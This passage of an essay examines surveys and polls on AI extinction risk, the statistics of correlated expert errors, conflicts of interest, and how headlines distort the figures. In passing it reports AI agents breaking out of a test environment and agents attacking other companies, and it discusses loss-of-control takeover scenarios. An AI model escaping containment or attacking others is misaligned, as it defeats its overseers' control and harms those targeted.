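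Smaller questions can meet the conditions better. A researcher who trains AI models learns within days whether a method works, and a security specialist learns which defences attackers get past. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes when the deadline is near. The superforecasters had been further off than the experts about AI in 2022, but in LEAP's 2026 survey they expected faster progress than the experts did on the longest tasks. Their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Nobody yet knows whether the superforecasters corrected by the right amount.

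M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades collecting expert judgements for public policy, argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation* (2014) that expert elicitation makes sense only when some people know enough to support a prediction. He recommends long, careful interviews that define every quantity, ask for evidence on each side and counteract overconfidence. A 15-minute online survey can't do this. Morgan also advises against routinely averaging the answers of experts who disagree about how the world works, because the average may describe a world that none of them believes in. Averaging the two sides in the adversarial collaboration, for example, would misrepresent both.

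### Why a large sample does not remove a shared error

Asking many people usually makes an estimate more accurate, because one person's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging doesn't correct an error that everyone makes. On AI, the superforecasters and the experts both forecast too low, and a larger group of similar people would have done the same.

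Statisticians can calculate how much a shared error costs. Suppose that *n* judges each estimate the same quantity, and that their errors have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a variance of σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as more judges join. If instead every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance is

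σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the errors of *n* experts correlate with one another at *r*, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as an average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judgements. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers answered the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment. If their errors correlated at 0.2, their average would be only as accurate as an average of 1,321 / (1 + 1,320 × 0.2), or about five, independent judgements.

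| Number of judges | Worth if *r* = 0.05 | Worth if *r* = 0.2 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,321 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.2, respondents beyond the first hundred add almost nothing, because any number of them is equivalent to at most five independent ones (1/*r*). Surveying another 1,321 researchers of the same kind would therefore help less than finding a few people whose errors have different causes, such as historians of past disasters or engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants.

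The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and measuring it would require knowing the true risk. Answers ranging from 0% to 70% show that individuals disagree widely, but the answers as a group could still be too high or too low. The correlation is probably above zero, because the researchers read many of the same papers, have no past case to learn from, and answered a question with the same wording and percentage format. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

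Surveys, prediction markets and computer models have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues also find this reassuring, and they describe the methods as independent. The methods are only partly independent, because people who bet on prediction markets read the surveys, and survey respondents read about the models. The shared movement is therefore stronger evidence than any one method would give, but weaker than it would be if the three were fully independent.

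The calculation is only about how close the researchers' average is likely to be to the truth. A survey with 1,321 answers is still far better than one with five for finding out what researchers believe.

### What agreement can support

Surveys show that some serious researchers worry about extinction, even if those researchers are all mistaken. It is harder to derive a particular probability from the surveys. Suppose a reader starts with a 1% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. She thinks the level of concern in the surveys is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, since researchers would notice some real signs of danger but might also worry without cause. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by three, from 1:99 to 3:99, so her estimate rises to about 3%. If she thinks researchers would be equally concerned either way, she should stay at 1%. She should not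 simply adopt the researchers' median in either case.

The researchers' disagreement is another reason for caution. The lowest and highest quarters of the 2024 answers are far apart, so many experts must be far from whatever estimate the evidence best supports.

According to Portfolio, Grace's team thinks researchers at the most advanced AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 results, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results were published. Researchers who have since seen AI agents break out of a test environment might answer differently.

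### Whether a rough 5% justifies action

The often-quoted 5% is the 2023 median, and the 2024 median was 10%. Both are so uncertain that the difference between them matters less than whether any such estimate is a good enough reason to act.

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments cannot avoid guessing how dangerous AI is, because restricting its development is a bet that the danger is large and leaving it unrestricted is a bet that the danger is small. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often a better basis for policy than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good answer to people who treat an uncertain risk as zero.

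The size of the possible loss strengthens the case for acting. If the risk of extinction were 5% and a policy cut it by a tenth, the policy would save an expected 40 million of the eight billion people now alive. If the risk were 0.05%, the same policy would still save an expected 400,000. On this reasoning, even a reader who thinks the surveys exaggerate the danger a hundredfold should want to act.

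The weakness of this argument is that it would support almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every extra safety measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Strict rules may also do harm by favouring large companies over new ones, concentrating power in a few laboratories or slowing the development of useful medicines, and nobody can count the inventions they might have prevented.

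The calculation also assumes that the policy would cut the risk by a tenth, and this assumption is usually the main point of dispute. The main surveys measure how likely experts think a disaster is, not how much they think a given law would change the odds. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts for forecasts under different policies. Without such forecasts, even a low estimate is ambiguous. As a reader commented under Hanania's article on the surveys, optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will regulate AI. If so, their optimism can't be used as a reason not to regulate, because it depends on regulation happening.

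A rough estimate of 5% is a good reason for measures that are useful across a wide range of risks, such as training people to evaluate AI systems, tracking the systems' abilities and planning for emergencies. Sarma and colleagues favour measures like these because they are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The estimate alone is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban or for abandoning all restrictions. Those decisions need evidence about what the measure would achieve and what its drawbacks would be.

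### Marketing, ideology and reassurance

Critics often suspect that AI companies talk about danger because it helps their business. Warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors. Any strict rules that result may also be easier for large companies to follow than for small rivals. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in The Economist that some of the grandest claims about AI's progress may come "with at least one eye on marketing".

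Company leaders' predictions about AI's abilities can be checked for exaggeration. Todd's scorecard suggests that the leaders did exaggerate, but only slightly, and that they were closer to the truth than most people who dismissed their claims as hype. This shows that a person with something to sell can still be roughly right, but not that the leaders' warnings about extinction are accurate.

Many people who warn about AI also have little to sell. Academics gave the same median risk as industry researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google before speaking freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In his post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he insists, "This is not a marketing stunt," and adds that executives soften their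 language in the press. A former employee no longer has a product to promote but may gain an audience, and Coxon's post had 24.1 million views.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies, in a series described by the Czech site SMARTmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His reason for staying sounds sincere, but it is also convenient, since it lets him keep his job at a company he worries about. Palisade found its interviewees mainly through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

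Warnings can also come from ideology or professional interest. Organisations connected with effective altruism have funded much of the research on extinction risk, and someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent a disaster would find it hard to conclude that the danger was never serious.

People who offer reassurance also have interests, though critics mention these less often. A company that sells AI to hospitals and banks wants its customers to feel safe and its regulators to leave it alone. Researchers may resist the idea that their life's work is dangerous, and those who study present-day harms compete with those who study extinction for grants and public attention. Money can also make motives hard to judge. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Hanania's article about how little the experts agree, but used its advertisement there to describe AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems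 pursue the goals people intend) as perhaps the most important issue of our time.

A claim can be less informative when the speaker has an interest in making it, though the interest does not make it false. A useful test is to ask what the speaker would have said if he had believed the opposite. An executive's warning of danger is not evidence of danger if he would have given it whether or not he was worried, and the same applies to a sales director's assurance that her product is safe if she would have given it in any case. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as a call for slower development from employees whose shares would lose value as a result, or a safety researcher's public admission that the danger is smaller than he had thought.

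### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. They are the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their past record.

Goldman suggests that laypeople, who may not be able to judge technical arguments, watch how each side responds to the other's objections. An expert who answers objections in detail gives them more reason for trust than one who repeats a slogan or calls the objection crazy. This test can expose weak advocates on both sides of the AI debate. It is less useful for comparing the best ones, since participants in the adversarial collaboration discussed each other's arguments for many hours and hardly changed their minds.

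Goldman also warns against simply counting supporters. If a hundred followers would believe whatever their teacher said, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. In the calculation for shared errors, this is a correlation of 1. A letter with a thousand signatures from one community may therefore deserve less weight than similar conclusions from ten people who started with different assumptions.

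It is unusually hard to judge from credentials whose estimates of extinction risk deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' technical knowledge against superforecasters' skill. Awards do not settle the question either, since Hinton and LeCun share the Turing Award and disagree almost completely about the risk.

Goldman thought that a past record might be the best evidence available to a layperson, because anyone can check, for example, whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day. The record so far favours forecasters who expected rapid progress in AI capabilities and those who expected little effect on the economy by now. Neither result shows who is right about extinction. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters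 gave this a 1% probability, and the experts gave it 9%.

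## How findings change in press releases, headlines and social media posts

A survey result usually reaches the public in several steps. The researchers summarise their paper, a press office or a journalist shortens the summary, an editor writes a headline, and readers post it with a comment. Someone can drop a condition or a deadline at any step, and people further along can't tell it is missing. Many of the articles discussed here contain the correct result a few paragraphs below the wrong one. The researchers introduced some of the mistakes themselves.

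### The 5% figure from the 2023 survey

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on the third. AI Impacts accurately summarizes this in its FAQ as a median view that puts "at least a 5% chance on extinction or similar from advanced AI". Scientific American reported, also accurately, that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

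Other reporters were less exact when the results appeared in January 2024. In his IFLScience article, Felton wrote of the researchers, "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent." This makes the median answer sound like a joint estimate. It also leaves out that the mean on the general version was 16.2%, and that more than four in ten respondents gave 10% or more.

Semafor reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" that AI could pose an existential threat. This omits the words "at least", so a researcher who answered 40% would be reported as giving a 5% chance. Semafor also reported that nearly 58% agreed that AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences". That figure is the share who gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 5% chance, assuming that HLMI will exist. The share who think AI could have such consequences must be higher,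 because it also includes anyone who gave a lower chance, such as 2%.

A sentence like "58% of researchers see at least a 5% chance" contains two percentages, a share of researchers and a probability, which are easy to confuse. Misreporting it as "5% of researchers are worried" would make the concern look like a fringe opinion, held by about 139 of the 2,778 respondents, while "researchers see a 58% chance" would make disaster look more likely than not.

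The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* kept the words "or greater" in the headline and made clear that the risk depended on very capable AI being built. It was less accurate about the outcome, because respondents had been shown extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The article also quoted Katja Grace, who had told New Scientist that "most AI researchers don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", and that this general belief is much more telling than the exact percentage. Her interpretation is easier to defend than the 5% figure, but it doesn't contain a number, and most headlines were about the 5%.

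Mistakes can also make a danger look smaller. Scientific American ran the headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but nobody can know that a survey exaggerates a risk without knowing how large the risk is. In the line below the headline, the magazine suggested only that the survey "may have been biased", which is what the critics in the article argue.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Campaigners and commentators have often repeated that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin helped to spread the claim in a New York Times essay in March 2023, which cited the 2022 AI Impacts survey. They mentioned disempowerment, which many later versions left out, but they presented the figure as an answer about future AI systems in general. The median answer to the general question was 5%. The 10% came from a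 version about losing control of AI, which AI Impacts showed to only some respondents. In April 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out on her blog that 162 of the roughly 700 survey participants had answered that version.

The number is now correct, since 51% of respondents to the 2024 survey gave at least 10%, but the people who made the claim in 2023 cited a survey that did not support it. Most versions of the claim also still get the outcome wrong. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The respondents' 10% also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

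MIRI, where Scher works, argues that superintelligence built with current methods would end in catastrophe. The Washington Examiner described Grace as a researcher there too. Her connection with MIRI does not make the survey wrong, but people who hear Scher cite it may assume it is an independent check on MIRI's views.

Portfolio handled the same results more carefully, warning readers that the outcome was broader than extinction. It also used the survey to argue that concern about AI is neither new nor limited to a few outspoken insiders. The timing supports that argument, since AI Impacts collected the answers 21 months before the insiders' warnings of September 2026.

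### One panel, several different catastrophes

The MIT FutureTech panel rated 24 kinds of risk separately, and a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The researchers warned against combining the figures.

In a press release, the University of Queensland (2026), one of the universities behind the study, quoted its academic Michael Noetel as saying that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" over five years. Noetel's statement is correct if the panel's figures are, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of a catastrophe from any single risk. But by that reasoning he could have said "more than 20 per cent", since the panel gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone. The 10 per cent figure was a cut-off that the researchers had chosen for comparing risks, but in the release it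 looks like the panel's estimate of the overall danger.

NDTV also dropped "at least", reporting that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, but it kept the financial threshold and the condition that nobody introduces further safeguards. It also wrote that the report placed the AI race among the top five threats to humanity. MIT Sloan lists "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe harms the panel identified, but the panel rated only risks from AI and did not compare them with nuclear war or pandemics.

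The change in meaning was greater in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Its opening sentence gives a 20% chance that within five years AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm that could kill millions". The panel estimated how likely such capabilities were to cause a catastrophe, not how likely AI was to gain them. A catastrophe must be less likely, because AI would first have to gain the capabilities. The sentence also mentions only deaths, so a reader would not realise that a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe.

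IDM, an Australian trade publication, gave the full threshold in its second sentence, but its headline was *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Few people who saw only the headline would have thought of a $100 billion loss. IDM also reported that an earlier forecasting tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure came only from the tournament's AI experts. The researchers' paper contains the same mistake, so a journalist who checked the article against it would not have noticed the error.

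### From a resignation to world news

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right and added his own estimate. The next day, Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of BBC Newsnight, asked Geoffrey Hinton about that estimate. The table is based mainly on the long quotations in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

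| Speaker | Probability that AI kills everyone | Time limit | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | None given ("could") | End of the decade | Describes what "the people building AI" believe |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Next ten years | "I personally think"; considers the risk from present chatbots low |
| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Ten years, in the question | "Nobody knows how to estimate it" |

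Some headlines kept the most important details. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* continues with "in the next 10 years, Anthropic safety researcher says", which attributes the estimate to one person and gives the period it covers. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) also attributes the estimate to one researcher but gives no time frame.

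The Los Angeles Times reported Hubinger's estimate correctly in the body of its article. In the summary at the top, it wrote that "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". This combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed to several people a forecast that neither man had made. The difference is large, because if a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk before the end of the decade would be only about 3% or 4%.

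Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) understated Hubinger's estimate, which was more than 10%. It began by stating that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years, but even a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero. "Acknowledged" also suggests that researchers had finally admitted an established fact. They were giving opinions, and many of their colleagues had signed a public statement about extinction three years earlier.

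Hinton's remarks changed most between the studio and social media. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he told Derbyshire that the risk was extremely difficult to estimate and that it would be "very foolish" to put it as low as 1%. He then said that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." Derbyshire repeated the 10% figure back to him without that caveat, and when he said yes, she replied, "Wow... oh my God."

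Newsnight's post on X quoted only that last exchange. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) reproduces the post with seven reactions to it. None of them mentions Hinton's doubts, and several are about Derbyshire. One person wrote that her response "gave me chills", and another that presenters were now "breaking character". The post showed readers that a presenter was shocked, which is not evidence about the risk, and left out the part of the interview that would have helped them judge the number.

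Even with the caveat, Hinton's answer is weaker than an estimate of his own, because Derbyshire mentioned the figure first and Hinton judged whether it was reasonable. Someone whose own answer would have been 5% or 20% could also call 10% "not unreasonable". But Hinton had just rejected 1% as too low, so the caveat was not meant to reassure anyone. He meant that the uncertainty is large and doesn't support the view that the danger is negligible.

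The caveat appeared in NDTV Profit's written report, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, and in those from International Business Times Australia and NDTV, but not in their headlines. A later NDTV article omitted the caveat, stating only that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance".

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) kept the caveat in the text of its article but left it out of the headline, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), which means roughly "'AI godfather' Hinton: AI disaster is getting closer, and a 10% chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering". The article also attributes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% to Coxon. It drew on a Business Insider report on the BBC interview, and Newsnight's post had mentioned only "an Anthropic researcher", which may explain the error.

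The first half of that headline reports a real change. Hinton told the programme that he used to expect such a disaster in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come in ten years or less. Newspapers had reported his 2024 estimate as a 10–20% chance within three decades. The new percentage was no higher but covered a much shorter period, so a reader who compared only the percentages would have concluded that Hinton was no more worried than before.

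By 10 September other researchers had also given warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline mentions extinction, but the quoted words do not. Christiano has been unusually clear about the difference between loss of control and extinction, and his 2023 estimates imply that most people would survive in about half of the possible AI takeovers.

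### A poll of 103 researchers

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

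Playtech, a Romanian site, put "almost 40%" in its headline, counting only the researchers who chose to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers favour "slowing or stopping" development, which adds those who wanted a suspension (39.2 + 15.7 = 54.9%). Both figures are consistent with the poll, and the combined one fairly represents how many researchers want development to be slower than it is now. The word "stopping" is less fair because the option was a temporary suspension, and a reader might think that these researchers want to end frontier AI development for good.

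"More than half" is also less certain than it sounds. The three percentages are consistent with 102 answers, of which 40 were for slowing down, 16 for a suspension and 26 for the current pace. The majority is therefore 56 people to 46, and it would disappear if five of the 56 had answered differently. Even if the sample were random, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. It is also unclear how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people declined. Playtech told its readers that the poll does not represent a scientific consensus. In the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2024, researchers who wanted a slower pace did not outnumber those who wanted a faster one. The two surveys used different questions and were almost two years apart, so comparing them doesn't show whether opinion has shifted.

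The French site Alliancy gave the poll a third emphasis. The headline of its article, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, adds that researchers mainly fear how people will use AI. The poll supports this too, since 37.9% named human misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years and 20.4% named AI systems that pursue unintended goals. A subheading reports that more than half of the researchers want to slow down. The article also mentions that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. People less worried about AI could have based a headline on the 48.5% who expect it to be good for humanity in the long run.

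Alliancy opens by reporting that nearly two-thirds of the researchers find it plausible that AI could become a major threat to humanity within five years. In Playtech's fuller account, the question was about AI capable of improving itself. Alliancy mentions this condition two sentences later, but only for the 30.4% who found the scenario very plausible. One researcher might use "plausible" for a 5% chance and another for a 50% chance, so the two-thirds figure can't be compared with the percentages from other surveys.

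### Mistakes that recur

Almost any finding can change in several of these ways. In an invented example, researchers in a survey give a median chance of 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a million people by 2050 if governments pass no new laws. Each sentence in the next table differs from that finding in one main way.

| What changed | What a reader might see | Why it is wrong |
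|---|---|---|
| Probability became a share | "One in ten researchers expects an AI catastrophe by 2050 without new laws" | Perhaps none of them thinks a catastrophe is likely |
| Catastrophe became extinction | "Researchers see a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2050 without new laws" | Almost everyone could survive a disaster that kills a million people |
| The time limit disappeared | "Researchers see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe without new laws" | They might give 30% if the question had no deadline |
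| The condition disappeared | "Researchers see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050" | They might give 3% if they expected strict laws |

Another common mistake is to attribute one person's estimate to "experts". In late September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* attributed the estimate to him by name. *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, also named him in the text, but its headline presented the estimate as a frightening warning from experts that the risk of extinction is at least 10%. The article quotes several other researchers who criticise the companies, but only Nanda gives the 10% estimate.

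Yeni Akit gave one sentence near the end of its article to a joint paper by leading researchers, describing it as a call for politicians to oversee AI that improves itself. The Brazilian magazine Exame, apparently covering the same paper, emphasised the danger instead, in a headline about AI development becoming uncontrollable. The paper made weaker claims about how soon this might happen, describing forecasts that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 as tentative extrapolations.

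A short report can avoid most of these problems. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. It quotes the poll's definition in full, which sets a 2050 deadline and counts a permanent loss of human control. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, some respondents called it low, and others thought too little is known to estimate it. The headline describes researchers as divided, although one that gave only the 80% figure would probably have attracted more readers.

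Repetition is harder to notice, because each article can be accurate. Slashdot repeated a BBC report about Hubinger's post, and 凤凰网 repeated another outlet's account of Hinton's response to Hubinger's figure. These stories rested on one estimate and one opinion that the estimate was not unreasonable, but a person who read about the September warnings in five places might feel that five sources had confirmed a 10% risk. Hinton's opinion adds something, since he has thought about the question for years and could have rejected the figure, but further articles about the same interview do not.

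International Business Times Australia also overstated how much experts agree. It described Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Dario Amodei's 10–25% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim", that AI's present course is not safe. The four men do agree on that, but their estimates are not evidence for one another. Amodei's range is for a catastrophe that people might survive and has no deadline, and someone who is almost certain of extinction disagrees strongly with someone who puts it at 10%.

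News reports that contain the same mistake can also seem to confirm each other. In the July letter, AI company employees asked for tools that would make it possible to slow development if necessary, but CNN described the letter in its headline as a call for a slowdown. In September the Los Angeles Times wrote that the signatories had urged the government "to coordinate a global slowdown".

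## What audiences take from the reports, and how to report them accurately

Many people will see a headline about a survey of AI researchers, but most will never read the survey. Opinion polls measure how worried the public is, and experiments can test whether a particular message changes people's views, but neither has yet shown what people learn from figures about expert opinion.

### Public concern about extinction

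In September 2026, a few days after researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%.

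Like "plausible" in the Cybernews poll, "moderate" can mean very different probabilities to different people. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, so an editor could have reported either a majority or a minority. The headline of Landymore's Futurism article, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), describes a feeling, but respondents had judged a level of risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That wording is too weak, because it also fits people who think the risk is small.

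Other polls in 2026 produced very different totals. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers US adults.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it is likely |
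| Public First for Politico, September | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% said very or somewhat concerned |

Events over the summer may explain some of the difference, but one question is also much easier to agree with than the other. People can be "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen without thinking it is likely.

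In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters considered extinction from AI likely but did not put AI in their top two, and the headline said they "don't care". As in the UCL survey of researchers, a low ranking doesn't show a lack of concern.

The answer options also affect how many people seem to want a pause. Politico's respondents mainly chose between pausing AI development (48%) and continuing it (31%). When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over full-speed development would probably prefer something in between.

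About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, since people can believe an executive is sincerely worried and still not trust him to act responsibly.

### YouGov's question since 2023

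The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In its first such poll, YouGov (2023) found 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, with 13% not sure. The table adds together the "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers. Its late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, and its 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

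| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

YouGov ran the second April poll partly because readers had criticised the first. That poll had asked about a pause in AI development, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction. In the new poll, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, asked about extinction in general first and let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total stayed at 46%.

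Other answers in that poll help interpret "somewhat concerned". AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Fewer respondents were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about AI causing it, so naming a specific cause seems to raise concern. AI researchers' answers showed a similar pattern when the AI Impacts question mentioned loss of control.

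### Why timing does not show what changed people's minds

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it doesn't show that the September warnings caused the increase. During that time millions of people started using chatbots, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, and President Trump dismissed fears about AI. Concern had also risen from 36% to 43% between late 2024 and June 2025, more than a year before the warnings.

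Earlier warnings did not have an obvious effect either. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, and concern was slightly lower that November than it had been in April. Concern might have fallen further without the statement, but a poll can't show that.

Some of the political gap predated September. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology might end the human race. The warnings may have widened the gap by persuading mainly liberals, or people may have taken their views from politicians they already trusted. Even polls from the weeks before and after the warnings could not separate these explanations, because Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in the same week.

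The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". Yet in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The polls were taken about a week apart, and journalists could cite the first to report that Americans largely agree about AI or the second to report that they are divided.

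### What frightening headlines change

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They decided at random who saw each message, which let them test for cause and effect.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

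The headlines about existential risk modestly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in every group still thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe.

The evidence that the headlines do not distract people is slightly more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the results as a whole support the title. But part of the complaint is that talk of extinction diverts money and effort. The experiments don't test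 this, because participants rated each risk separately and didn't have to choose between them as a government with a fixed budget does.

### An evening at Harvard

A talk gives people much more to think about than a few headlines do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares co-wrote the study that measured his own effect on the audience.

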